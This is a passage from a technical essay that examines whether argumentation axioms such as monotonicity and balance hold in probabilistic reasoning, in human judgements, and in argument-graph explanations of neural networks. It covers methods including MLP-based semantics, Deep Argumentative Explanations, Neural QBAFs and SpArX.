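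This gives the base score a clearer meaning than a neuron's bias seemed to have, but the base score may not equal the prior when missing evidence is informative. Suppose each of two reporters says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and otherwise says "no". A "no" then counts against the claim as heavily as a "yes" counts for it. To compute the right answer, a logistic neuron that receives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" needs weights of 2.77 and a base score of 0.06. That base score is the probability of the claim after two "no" answers, while the prior is still 0.5.

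Intermediate strengths give only approximately correct results. A supporter of strength 0.5 and weight 1.39 raises an even prior to 0.67. If 0.5 is the chance that the reporter knows anything, and an ignorant reporter tosses a coin, the correct figure is 0.65.

Dependence between reports is a bigger problem. Suppose the second of the two reports copies the first. Given the first, the second would appear whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80. Strict monotonicity wrongly requires the strength to rise. Ordinary monotonicity allows the strength to stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer this version. If the second reporter is equally likely to have copied or judged for herself, two agreeing reports give a probability of 0.86. Strict monotonicity then gets the direction right, but the logistic sum is still too high at 0.94.

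Balance can also fail when reports are copied. Suppose three reports support a claim, but two are copies of the third, and two independent reports oppose it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Pairing each opposing report with a supporting one leaves one supporter over, so the strengthening axiom requires the topic's final strength to be above 0.5. But the evidence amounts to one report for the claim and two against, which gives 0.2.

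### When more support should lower confidence

A copied report is merely redundant, but in other cases an extra piece of supporting evidence should make a careful reasoner less confident, which even non-strict monotonicity forbids.

Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. There is a 1% chance that the police have run the identity parade so badly that every witness will pick the suspect. Otherwise, each witness independently picks a guilty suspect with probability 0.5 and an innocent one with probability 0.1. If every witness picks the suspect, Bayes's rule gives:

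| Witnesses, all identifying the suspect | Probability of guilt if a flawed parade were impossible | Probability of guilt with a 1% chance of a flawed parade | Probability that the parade was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Ten honest witnesses would rarely all pick the same suspect, even a guilty one, so unanimity becomes evidence that the identity parade was flawed. A flawed parade is equally likely to produce unanimity whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so the probability of guilt moves back towards the prior. If an eleventh witness then fails to pick the suspect, this rules out a flawed parade, and the probability of guilt jumps from 0.52 to above 0.999. That failure alone would have been evidence of innocence, so an attacking argument has strengthened the claim it attacks.

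Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect with error rates based on a psychological experiment. In their model, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, and a biased identity parade raises both figures to 90%. If 1% of parades are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty.

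The effect depends on the flaw. Gunn and colleagues note that if witnesses at a biased parade can still partly tell the guilty from the innocent, confidence falls at first but later rises back towards certainty. If the flaw is more common with guilty suspects, confidence levels off above the prior.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives other conditions under which more supporting evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis. It also discusses the "weak evidence effect", in which weak evidence for a claim makes people less convinced of it. This can be sound reasoning when better evidence would have been easy to find, though earlier explanations treated it as an error. Suppose a lawyer presents only the best evidence available. Innocent clients have an alibi 60% of the time and can always produce a character reference. Guilty clients have an alibi 10% of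 the time and a reference 80% of the time. Having a reference is therefore slight evidence of innocence. But if the lawyer offers only a reference, someone who initially thought the client was 50% likely to be innocent should lower that probability to 36%.

A neural network trained on such cases could learn to lower its confidence at the right point. If we explain the network with a graph in which ten identifications directly support guilt, no monotone semantics can reproduce that drop. Someone who treated monotonicity as a test of good reasoning would then count the network's correct behaviour as a fault.

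A defender of the axioms can reply that an argument's strength is not a probability. Prakken, in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, distinguishes three senses of strength. Logical strength is how well premises support a conclusion, dialectical strength is how well an argument holds up against opponents, and rhetorical strength is persuasiveness. He argues that one must choose among these senses before assessing a gradual semantics. Making that choice does not obviously justify the axioms, however. Prakken (2024), in *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength*, measures dialectical strength by the number of ways opponents could successfully attack an argument as the debate expands, and shows that this measure violates most of the principles in the literature.

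### Do people's judgements follow the axioms?

If strength means persuasiveness, how people judge arguments is directly relevant. The closest thing to a test of monotonicity is an experiment in which the same people rate a claim before and after they read an objection. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated a 2010 experiment of this kind with 130 volunteers instead of 20. In one example, the first argument was that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The objection was that the battery had been changed that day, and the reply to the objection was that the garage was closed, so nobody could have changed it.

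The 103 people who finished rated the initial conclusion 5.61 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating fell after they saw the attacking argument and rose to only 5.21 after the counterattack. Besnard and Hunter's rule also gives only a partial recovery. A separate group saw all three arguments at once and gave an average rating of 5.12, so gradual presentation probably does not explain the incomplete recovery. It is harder to rule out that some participants thought the arguments attacked each other, in which case the counterattack would not fully defend the first argument.

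Other experiments test neighbouring principles. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, gave 98 students sixteen tasks. In each, the students rated up to four short arguments from "very weak" to "very strong". One group read only the text, while another also saw a diagram of the attacks. The average rates of compliance were:

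| Principle | Text only | Text and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: unconnected arguments do not affect each other's ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a task: arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between tasks: graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence: an unattacked argument beats any attacked one | 47% | 73% |
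| Maximality: an unattacked argument gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

The groups had 57 and 41 members, although the paper contradicts itself about which was which.

A diagram did not help in every study. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people in Britain and the United States and showed each three arguments, in which C attacks B and B attacks A. Between 44% and 70% of each group followed void precedence, and the diagram made no significant difference. Only 10% to 17% followed simple reinstatement, which requires C to be at least as strong as A, and A to be stronger than B. Random ratings on the study's five-point scale would satisfy void precedence 24% of the time and reinstatement 16% of the time, so people showed some tendency towards void precedence but none towards reinstatement.

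*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports a similar split across two studies. Diagrams improved compliance with the four principles of the first study, but not with newly added ones such as simple reinstatement. A short tutorial helped with several principles, as did asking people to draw the graph themselves. The paper suggests that people's intuitions about one argument defending another differ from researchers'.

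These results are weaker evidence against balance and monotonicity than they may appear, because the experiments had no base scores. In one of Petrović and colleagues' examples, A asserts that it will not rain, B points to the clouds, and C replies that clouds of that type do not produce rain. Many people would find A weak because it gives no reason. With base scores of 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C, the quadratic energy model gives A a final score of 0.18 and B 0.37. This outcome violates simple reinstatement but is consistent with every axiom the model satisfies. Similarly, someone who gives an unattacked argument a middling rating violates maximality but may satisfy stability, which only requires such an argument to keep its base score.

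People also disagree about which statements attack which. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, collected 80 responses from 69 people, who read one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines. At five points in each dialogue, the participants said how the statements were related. In the first dialogue, one speaker says that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the other answers that the staff are often exposed to the virus and would benefit from them. Of the 40 people who judged this exchange, 18 saw the answer as an attack and 18 saw it as support. This was probably because the task was new to them, since most called it an attack later. No more than half of the 40 identified all the attacks that Polberg and Hunter had intended at any stage, and only 30% did at the last stage.

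Participants also drew on knowledge that the dialogues did not mention, and new, correct information did not always change their beliefs. This does not necessarily violate strict monotonicity, because a reader who does not see a statement as an objection, or does not believe it, has no reason to treat it as an attacker.

Better experiments could remove some of these ambiguities, but they would still show how people argue, not how they should argue. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are notoriously poor at reasoning about probability, but no one has abandoned probability theory because of this. Compliance rates can show whether users will find a semantics natural or persuasive, but not that ten unanimous witnesses deserve more trust than two.

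### Repairing the graph

Defenders of the axioms usually reply that the probabilistic examples use the wrong graphs. A graph that lists a report and its copy as separate supporters omits the fact that one came from the other. Both reports could instead support an intermediate argument, "the first reporter saw it happen", which then supports the claim with weight 1.39. Since no strength can exceed 1, no number of copies can raise the claim's strength above 0.80.

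The identity parade is harder to repair. Adding the argument "the parade was flawed", which attacks guilt and gains support from every identification, isn't enough. Under the logistic rule, this argument can subtract no more than its weight, while each new witness adds ln 5, or 1.61. With enough witnesses, guilt would return to near certainty, although the correct answer is close to 0.5.

The flaw therefore has to weaken the identifications. For the logistic rule to give the right probabilities, each identification would need a strength of 0.95 with one witness, 0.52 with three and 0.006 with ten. One way to do this without creating a cycle is to give each witness two arguments, "she picked the suspect" and "her choice is informative". The first supports both the second and "the parade was flawed", which attacks the second. With ten witnesses, the graph grows from 11 arguments and 10 edges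 to 22 arguments and 40 edges, and someone still has to find weights that produce the right strengths.

Some researchers change the formalism instead. Rapberger and colleagues allow sets of arguments to attack or support a target jointly, so the combined effect of two reports need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Spaans and Doder assign probabilities to the existence of arguments and attacks, then compute how likely each possible strength is. Polberg and Hunter favour assigning probabilities to whole graphs because people interpret the same dialogue differently.

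Such probabilities have to be updated on the evidence. Suppose one graph represents an honest identity parade, in which ten identifications raise the probability of guilt almost to 1, and another represents a flawed parade, in which it stays at 0.5. Weighting the graphs by their initial probabilities of 99% and 1% gives a probability of guilt of 0.995. The correct answer is 0.52, because ten unanimous witnesses raise the probability that the parade was flawed to 95%.

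The axioms can also fail when a graph represents more of an argument's content. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024) studies arguments with explicit premises and conclusions, and gives counterexamples to its versions of monotonicity for attack and for support. In one, a statement *c* is a premise of both an argument for *b* and an argument against *b*. Adding an argument for *c* raises the strength of a topic that relies on *b* from 0.4 to 0.5.

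Even a successful repair requires someone to know about the dependence before drawing the graph. Checking the axioms would not reveal that anything was missing, because the plain graph with ten supporters satisfies every axiom under the quadratic energy model.

Second, the repair weakens the guarantee that made the axioms attractive. In the larger graph, each identification affects the verdict along two paths, one raising the probability of guilt and the other lowering it. Monotonicity still holds at every argument, but it no longer determines whether another witness will help or harm the suspect. A user who wants to contest the verdict has to recompute the whole graph to find out.

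## Do neural networks satisfy the axioms automatically?

A network of logistic neurons satisfies many of the axioms regardless of what it has learned, even before training. Potyka proved this in the paper that introduced the MLP-based semantics, mostly by deriving consequences from a single equation.

### One equation for neurons and arguments

A logistic neuron adds its weighted inputs to its bias *b*, which is the log-odds of its base score β. In terms of odds, the whole calculation is:

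σ/(1 − σ) = β/(1 − β) × e^S

Aggregation computes *S*, the sum of the incoming strengths, each multiplied by its weight. Influence then multiplies the base score's odds by e^S.

A forward pass applies this equation to one layer after another. Suppose a hidden neuron with bias 0 receives inputs of 0.8 and 0.4, with weights +2 and −1. Then *S* is 1.2, the odds rise from 1 to 3.32, and the neuron's strength is 0.77. Suppose this neuron then feeds an output neuron through a weight of +3, and the output neuron has bias −1 (a base score of 0.27). Its *S* is 2.31 and its strength is 0.79. Computing the two activations in the usual way gives the same numbers. Potyka extends the semantics to graphs with cycles. Repeated updating is guaranteed to converge there if the largest weight times the largest number of edges into one argument is below 4.

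If every weight is +1 or −1, the axioms follow quickly. When attackers and supporters have equal total strength, *S* is 0 and e^S is 1, so the argument's strength equals its base score. This covers both stability and Franklin. When each supporter can be paired with a different attacker at least as strong, and some attacking strength is left over, *S* is negative and e^S is below 1. The argument's strength then falls below its base score, as weakening requires. A new attacker of strength *s* multiplies the odds by e^−s, which is never more than 1, so monotonicity holds.

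Directionality holds here, as it does for every semantics built from aggregation and influence. In a layered network, it means changing the weights into a neuron cannot affect earlier layers or other neurons in the same layer.

### The conditions on weights and base scores

Potyka assumes weights of +1 and −1 because earlier authors had stated the axioms for graphs without weights. Training almost never produces such weights, and some of the axioms fail as written with other weights. Suppose a neuron with base score 0.5 has a supporter of strength 0.9 with weight 0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.3 with weight −4. The supporter is stronger, so the strengthening axiom requires an activation above 0.5. But the weighted sum *S* is 0.45 − 1.2 = −0.75, which gives an activation of 0.32.

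Franklin fails for the same reason, since an attacker and a supporter of equal strength no longer cancel out if their weights differ in size. Stability, neutrality and directionality still hold. Monotonicity also holds, as long as only the strength of a single attacker or supporter changes and its weight stays the same.

The natural fix is to compare weighted strengths. Balance then requires a neuron's activation to exceed its base score exactly when *S* is positive. Every neuron with a strictly increasing activation function satisfies this, because it only restates that the neuron adds up its inputs and responds to the total.

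The other condition, which excludes base scores of 0 and 1, matters less for networks because those scores correspond to infinite biases, which no hidden or output neuron has. An input can have the value 0 or 1, but nothing attacks or supports an input. Alfano and colleagues object to cases in which an argument stays at 1 under attack. Such cases can arise in hand-drawn graphs, but the nearest case in a trained network is a base score such as 0.99, which a full-strength attacker lowers to 0.973.

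Potyka did not offer the theorem as a method of explanation, because dense networks remain hard to understand as argument graphs. He suggests instead building a small argument graph, translating it into a sparse network, and training the weights. Later researchers have followed this route. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) adopts the MLP-based semantics because it takes edge weights into account and is differentiable, which gradient-based training requires. *Deep Arguing* (2026) trains neural networks end to end through an argument graph whose arguments are data points and whose structure is itself learned. Because the argument graph in such a system helps make the prediction, researchers don't have to check whether it resembles the classifier it describes, as they still do for graphs extracted from a network after training.

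### Other activation functions

Most modern networks do not use logistic neurons. Ayoobi and colleagues extend the correspondence to any strictly increasing activation function φ, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1. The strength is φ(φ⁻¹(β) + S), where the inverse function φ⁻¹ recovers the bias from the base score β.

Ayoobi and colleagues also include ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU has no inverse, because it maps every negative number to 0. They set φ⁻¹(0) = 0 and state that the graph's strengths still equal the network's activations. Their proof assumes that φ⁻¹ recovers the bias, which is false when the bias is negative. If a ReLU neuron has bias −1 and a single supporter that contributes 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. In the graph, the base score is 0, so the recovered bias is also 0 and the strength is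 0.5.

Storing the bias itself alongside the base score would easily fix the error. The error doesn't affect the faithfulness measurements, which compare the original network with a smaller network and not with the graph. But it shows how an argument graph can satisfy an axiom that its network violates. Strengthening requires the lone supporter to raise the neuron above its base score of 0, which happens in the graph but not in the network.

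Negative activations cause a deeper problem, because the sign of a weight no longer determines the effect of an edge. Suppose a tanh neuron with bias 0 receives an activation of −0.8 through a weight of +1. The weight is positive, so the edge counts as a support, but it lowers the neuron from 0 to −0.66. Adding a supporter has weakened its target, which violates both monotony and strengthening. Reinforcement still holds, since raising the supporter from −0.8 to −0.5 raises the target to −0.46. Logistic networks can have the same problem in their first layer if rescaling makes below-average inputs negative.

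Argumentation theorists considered how arguments with negative strength should affect other arguments before anyone applied the question to neurons. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2016) gives implausible arguments negative strengths. It also defines an optional condition called reverse impact, under which support from an implausible argument acts as an attack, and an attack from one acts as support. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) still describes it as an open question whether support from a rejected argument should count against a claim or have no effect. Either answer seems defensible for a debate, but a tanh network follows reverse impact, because a negative activation reverses the sign of the contribution made through each weight.

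One solution is to label each edge by the sign of the weight multiplied by the activation. Albini and colleagues do this in a small illustrative network, where an argument's strength is the absolute value of its neuron's activation. An edge can then be a support for one input and an attack for another, so each graph explains a single prediction. They say that tanh neurons satisfy their version of monotonicity under this scheme, but their reasoning holds only while the target's activation is positive. When the activation is negative, a stronger attack can make the argument stronger. For example, if attackers contribute −0.5 to a neuron with no other input, its activation is −0.46 and its strength is 0.46. If they contribute −1, the activation is −0.76 and the strength rises to 0.76.

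### A test that every network passes

Potyka's proof makes no assumptions about data or training. Replacing all the weights of a logistic network with random numbers would produce a graph that still satisfies stability, neutrality, directionality and the weighted form of balance. The graph would also satisfy them if someone offered it as an explanation of a different network.

Suppose a one-neuron network approves loans, with a bias of 0, a weight of +1 on income and a weight of −1 on debt. A researcher accidentally swaps the labels and draws a graph in which debt supports approval and income attacks it. For an applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.2, the network outputs 0.67 and the graph outputs 0.33. The graph's output is wrong for every applicant whose income and debt differ, but because its weights are +1 and −1, it still satisfies every axiom in Potyka's theorem, with the same small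 exceptions at 0 and 1. Checking the axioms therefore would not reveal the mistake, though comparing the graph's outputs with the network's would.

An axiom can help distinguish good explanations from bad ones only if some candidate explanations could violate it. Whether any could violate it depends on what the axiom is supposed to apply to.

### Three readings of an axiom

The claim that an explanation "satisfies monotonicity" has at least three readings:

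| Reading | What must behave as the axiom requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The rule that computes an argument's strength from its direct attackers and supporters, on every graph | Proof |
| Surrogate's output | The strengths in one particular graph | Calculation on that graph |
| Network under intervention | The network's own activations and outputs when someone changes one of its parts | Experiment on the network |

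These readings can give different results. Ayoobi and colleagues use a small network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x₀ and x₁, is 1. Two of the network's four hidden neurons are active only when x₁ alone is 1, and the other two only when x₀ alone is 1. In the argument graph, x₁ supports the first pair and attacks the second, x₀ does the opposite, and all the hidden neurons support the output.

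Monotonicity holds at every argument in this graph. But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₀ is 0 and lowers it if x₀ is 1. In a simplified explanation with one edge straight from x₁ to the output, no label for that edge would satisfy monotonicity for both values of x₀. This failure shows that the simplification leaves out an interaction between the inputs.

The ReLU neuron with the negative bias shows how the last two readings differ. When the supporter appears, the strength in the graph rises, so the surrogate satisfies the axiom, but the neuron's output stays at 0. Only the third reading is a claim about the network's mechanism, and testing it requires an intervention.

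The first reading does not apply to methods that take strengths directly from the trained network instead of computing them with a formula. A proof about the resulting graphs shows that the second reading holds, but readers can easily mistake this for evidence of the third.

### Deep Argumentative Explanations

In Deep Argumentative Explanations, a framework by Albini and colleagues, the designer chooses which neurons or groups of neurons become arguments, what counts as attack and support, which quantity serves as strength, and which properties the strengths must satisfy. The main property, dialectical monotonicity, is a strict form of monotonicity. Additive monotonicity is more demanding and requires an argument's strength to equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers.

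They chose the relations and strengths with these properties in mind. One example is a text classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its arguments are the words of the article, 20 filters that detect short phrases, and the predicted topic. The strengths come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output's activation among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each neuron's share the same way, layer by layer. If the output is 2 and two filters contributed +3 and −1, their relevances are 3 and −1, so the first filter becomes a supporter of strength 3 and the second an attacker of strength 1.

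Additive monotonicity holds here because 3 − 1 = 2. Apart from complications with biases, it must always hold, because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only divides up a fixed total. Dialectical monotonicity then follows from ordinary addition. A classifier with random weights would give a graph with the same properties.

Albini and colleagues left attacks out of their graph for an image classifier, partly for simplicity. Filters that count against the predicted class therefore do not appear, and the part of monotonicity that concerns attackers does not apply.

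Their third example, a classifier for reoffending data, shows most clearly how a property can be true of the graph but false of the network. The classifier has eight hidden neurons, each of which applies tanh and then ReLU. The graph includes "critical supports", meant to mark cases where switching off one neuron would switch off another. The rule is that a support is critical if subtracting its contribution from the target's activation gives zero or less. Suppose the target's total input is 2, of which one feature contributes 1. The activation is tanh(2) = 0.96, and 0.96 − 1 is negative, so the support counts as critical. But without that feature the input would be 1 and the activation tanh(1) = 0.76, so the target would stay on. The rule gets this wrong because it subtracts a contribution made before tanh from a value computed after it. The graph still satisfies the required property, which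 Albini and colleagues call counter-factuality, because the property only restates the rule.

Albini and colleagues tested their explanations on pairs of similar inputs, which they made by translating texts into another language and back, adding noise to images, or changing one feature in a table. Even when the predicted probabilities differed by less than 5%, the activations of the intermediate neurons differed by 19% to 41% on average. This is good evidence that similar inputs and outputs do not guarantee a similar process in between. The researchers therefore propose a standard called deep-fidelity, under which explanations should be similar when the inputs, outputs and intermediate activations are all similar. When they kept only the pairs with similar activations, the average difference between the explanations' intermediate strengths fell by 32% to 56%.

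Deep fidelity is a weak test of an explanation whose strengths come from the same activations it is tested against. In the text classifier, the strengths of the intermediate arguments are magnitudes without signs, so swapping all the attack and support labels would not change the deep-fidelity result.

The experiments with people covered different ground. Albini and colleagues recruited 72 participants online and showed them parts of explanations for the news classifier, using only articles that it had classified with a probability above 0.95. A word cloud of typical phrases represented each filter. The main results were:

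| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the topic that best fits a filter's word cloud | Over 97% chose a topic that the filter strongly supported |
| Choose which of four phrases matches the filter's pattern | 65.5% correct, against 25% by guessing |
| Identify the topic from only the strongest supporter and attacker | Over 80% correct |
| Choose which of two words best fits the word cloud, where one supports the filter and the other attacks it | 85% chose the supporter |

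Participants also said these explanations gave more insight into the network than those from LIME or SHAP, another popular method that scores input features. They trusted these explanations more than SHAP's, but the difference in trust between these and LIME's was not statistically significant.

People evidently understood the graphs, and the labels mostly agreed with their judgement about which words belong to which topic. It is less clear how much the axioms contributed to this, because no comparison group saw a similar graph that violated monotonicity. The word clouds or the layered layout may account for most of the result. Participants also judged how plausible an edge was without seeing the effect of changing the neuron behind it.

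### Neural QBAFs

*Neural QBAFs* (Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach and proves twelve properties for its graphs. It also uses LRP, but keeps the sign of the relevance, so attackers have negative strength and supporters positive. Every base score is 0. The method groups all the arguments that represent the same neuron, and a group's strength is the sum of its attackers' and supporters' strengths.

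That sum is additive monotonicity, the first of the twelve properties, and most of the others follow from it in a line or two. A group with only attackers has negative strength because a sum of negative numbers is negative. A group with an extra attacker is weaker because it has one more negative term. The property that groups with higher base scores are stronger, if all else is equal, holds only vacuously because no group has a higher base score than another. Nothing attacks or supports input neurons, so they would have violated some of the properties. Sukpanichnant and colleagues therefore gave them imaginary attackers and supporters with the strengths needed for the sums to hold.

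They conclude that their graphs may align with human reasoning. The proofs give little support for this, because they would hold for any weights, including random ones. The properties also don't ensure that the labels describe how the neurons affect each other. Suppose a hidden neuron *h* has activation 2 and lowers the output by 1, so its relevance is −1. Its activation came from two earlier neurons, which contributed +3 and −1. LRP divides the −1 in the same proportions, giving the first neuron −1.5 and the second +0.5. The graph therefore shows the first neuron attacking *h*, even though that neuron activated *h*. The label is correct about the first neuron's effect on the output through *h*, but increasing that neuron's activation would increase *h*'s activation too.

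Biases cause another mismatch. The version of LRP in *Neural QBAFs* shares a neuron's bias equally among its inputs. If a neuron has a bias of 2 and two inputs, one contributing 0 and the other contributing 1, the input contributing 0 receives a relevance of 1 and appears as a supporter, even though removing it would change nothing.

The list of twelve contains no version of directionality, which LRP violates. Suppose a hidden neuron has activation 2 and a weight of +1 to an output that adds up its inputs. The neuron's relevance is 2. Raising the weight to +3 raises its relevance to 6, although nothing upstream of the neuron has changed. This is sensible for a measure of how much the neuron matters to the output, since such a measure has to depend on what lies between them. Whether directionality is a reasonable requirement therefore depends on which quantity the designer calls "strength".

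Sukpanichnant and colleagues then tried their method on VGG16, a well-known image classifier, and compared two ways of simplifying the graph. One treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as a group of neurons. The other comes from researchers at Google and groups activations by matrix factorisation, which tends to pick out particular regions of an image. Both versions used LRP and satisfied the same properties, but they gave different explanations for three images:

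| Image and predicted class | Grouped by filter | Grouped by factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Police van | Mostly the background and a red stripe, with the siren light among the top six factors | Mostly the background and a red stripe, with no siren light |
| Barbell | The plates matter more than the background, and also appear as a weak attacker | The background matters more than the plates |
| Diaper | The baby supports the prediction and the diaper attacks it | The background and the diaper contribute most, and the baby less |

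Three images judged by eye cannot show which grouping is better, and the researchers say more experiments are needed. The images do show that the twelve properties are not enough to determine which is better. For example, suppose four neurons have relevances of +3, −1, +2 and −1. Grouping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives two supporters, of strengths 2 and 1. Grouping them by sign gives a supporter of strength 5 and an attacker of strength 2. Both graphs add up to 3, as additive monotonicity requires, but only the second contains an attack.

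The two explanations of the diaper image may therefore be compatible. A filter that responds to diapers could lower the score while the region containing the diaper raises it overall. A user who sees only one of the graphs would still miss one of these effects.

### What a proved property is good for

The proofs are still useful. A graph that violates additive monotonicity would confuse readers regardless of how it relates to the network, because it might show supporters worth 5, attackers worth 1 and a topic with a strength of 2. A proof rules this out in advance for every input.

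Mossakowski and Neuhaus make a related case for the equivalence axiom. They call it a locality principle, because a reader can explain an argument's strength from its direct attackers and supporters without knowing the strengths in the rest of the graph, and they argue that this makes the results much easier to understand. One of Albini and colleagues' news graphs has 73 arguments, too many for most people to take in at once, but a reader can check a single filter against the words that feed into it.

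Potyka's theorem is also useful before any explanation exists. It shows that "attack" and "support" are reasonable words for how logistic neurons affect each other, because a negative weight always lowers its target's activation and a positive weight never does. The tanh example shows that this is not true of every network.

These are reasons to prefer a graph that satisfies the axioms over one that does not, when both describe the network equally well. However, a graph can satisfy the axioms and still describe the network inaccurately.

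The guarantee also holds only for the whole graph, which users rarely see. Albini and colleagues show only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers. Suppose a topic has three supporters of strength 1, three attackers of strength 0.5 and fourteen more attackers of strength 0.1. The visible arguments add up to 1.5, but the topic's strength is 0.1. Additive monotonicity holds in the full graph, but a user who adds up the visible arguments will find that the sum doesn't match the topic's strength.

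## How faithful are argument graphs extracted from small networks?

A graph can satisfy the axioms and still be inaccurate, so researchers have to compare each graph with the network it came from. Most published measurements involve SpArX, Ayoobi and colleagues' method for turning a network with merged neurons into a QBAF.

### How SpArX merges neurons

SpArX runs a trained network on a dataset and records the activation of every hidden neuron on every example. It treats two neurons in the same layer as similar if the sum of the squared differences between their activations is small. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each layer's neurons into a chosen number of groups. A compression ratio of 80% leaves one group for every five neurons.

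SpArX merges each group into one neuron. It averages the members' biases and incoming weights but adds up their outgoing weights, because one activation now replaces several. Suppose two neurons both have activation 0.5 and feed the output through weights of 1 and 3. Together they contribute 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The merged neuron has an outgoing weight of 4, so it also contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.

If the merged neurons differ, averaging their parameters does not average their activations. For example, two ReLU neurons whose totals before the activation function are +1 and −1 have activations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but a neuron with the average total of 0 has an activation of 0. Ayoobi and colleagues accept this because there is no simple formula for directly minimising the difference in activations. They do not retrain the merged network because they want to explain the original one.

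The same grouping can also produce a local graph, which explains one prediction. SpArX generates random inputs near the example being explained, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and rescales each edge so that the merged neuron passes on roughly what its members passed on for those inputs.

### Measuring the mismatch

Ayoobi and colleagues call a shortfall in prediction fidelity "input-output unfaithfulness" and a shortfall in structural faithfulness "structural unfaithfulness". A perfect match scores 0 on both:

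- **Input-output unfaithfulness** = Σ (network's output − merged network's output)², over all examples and outputs.
- **Structural unfaithfulness** = Σ (neuron's activation − activation of the merged neuron that replaced it)², over all examples and all hidden and output neurons.

The local versions multiply each example's term by a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input being explained.

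For the global graphs, the comparison is with Hessian Aware Pruning (HAP), a compression method that deletes the parameters to which a network is least sensitive. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They classified iris flowers (150 examples), breast tumours (569), and defendants in COMPAS, the reoffending data mentioned earlier (11,000). At 80% compression, the results were:

| Dataset | Input-output unfaithfulness, HAP | Input-output unfaithfulness, SpArX | Structural unfaithfulness, HAP | Structural unfaithfulness, SpArX |
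|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.28 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 0.21 | 116.20 | 2.34 |
| COMPAS | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

The gap on the breast cancer data is very large, but the test favours SpArX. K-means groups neurons by minimising squared differences between their activations, which is almost exactly what structural unfaithfulness measures. HAP has a different aim, and a neuron it deletes presumably counts as having activation 0, which would add that neuron's whole squared activation to the total. Ayoobi and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not make SpArX a better compression method in general.

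The structural score also has no natural scale. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every input. SpArX should also find the same groups, but the layer's contribution to structural unfaithfulness becomes 100 times larger. A score of 2.34 can therefore be compared with another method's score on the same network, but scores from different networks can't be used to decide which network has the more faithful graph.

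Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX's local graphs with LIME. At 80% compression, SpArX had an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.071 on the iris data, against 0.321 for LIME. SpArX also had the lower unfaithfulness on the breast cancer data (0.016 against 0.162) and on COMPAS (0.008 against 0.022). They then trained 15 larger networks to predict the type of forest on a piece of land from 54 features. On these networks, LIME's unfaithfulness was between 0.24 and 0.37, while SpArX's was at most 0.0064.

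In these tests, LIME used ridge regression, a much simpler model that fits a weighted sum of the features and so cannot represent interactions between them. With 54 features and seven forest types, it needs at most 378 weights. The largest forest network has five hidden layers of 500 neurons, and at 80% compression SpArX keeps 100 neurons in each layer and about 46,000 weights in total. SpArX ought to predict the network better, because it has over a hundred times as many weights, all taken from the network itself. A neural network or decision tree of similar size to the compressed network, fitted to the original network's outputs, would have been a stronger baseline.

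A graph with 46,000 edges is also no easier to read than most networks. The readable examples in the paper come from a COMPAS network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, which SpArX reduces to three at 85% compression. The reduced network agrees with the original on 94.6% of classifications. That is a good result for such a small graph, but Ayoobi and colleagues do not report its structural unfaithfulness. Their drawing also omits edges with low weights, so readers see a sparser graph than the one that achieved 94.6% agreement.

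### Errors that build up through the layers

SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the original network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, so the groups chosen for the second layer may no longer be the best ones. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, therefore compress one layer at a time, run the data through the partly compressed network, and use the new activations to group the next layer.

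They tested this on the breast cancer data with networks of up to 20 hidden layers, again at 80% compression. In the best case, a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, global input-output unfaithfulness fell by 59%, from 0.0337 to 0.0137. Structural unfaithfulness in the same network fell by only 7%, from 0.839 to 0.783. Across all nine networks, global structural unfaithfulness fell by 0.2% to 9%, and for local graphs it sometimes rose slightly.

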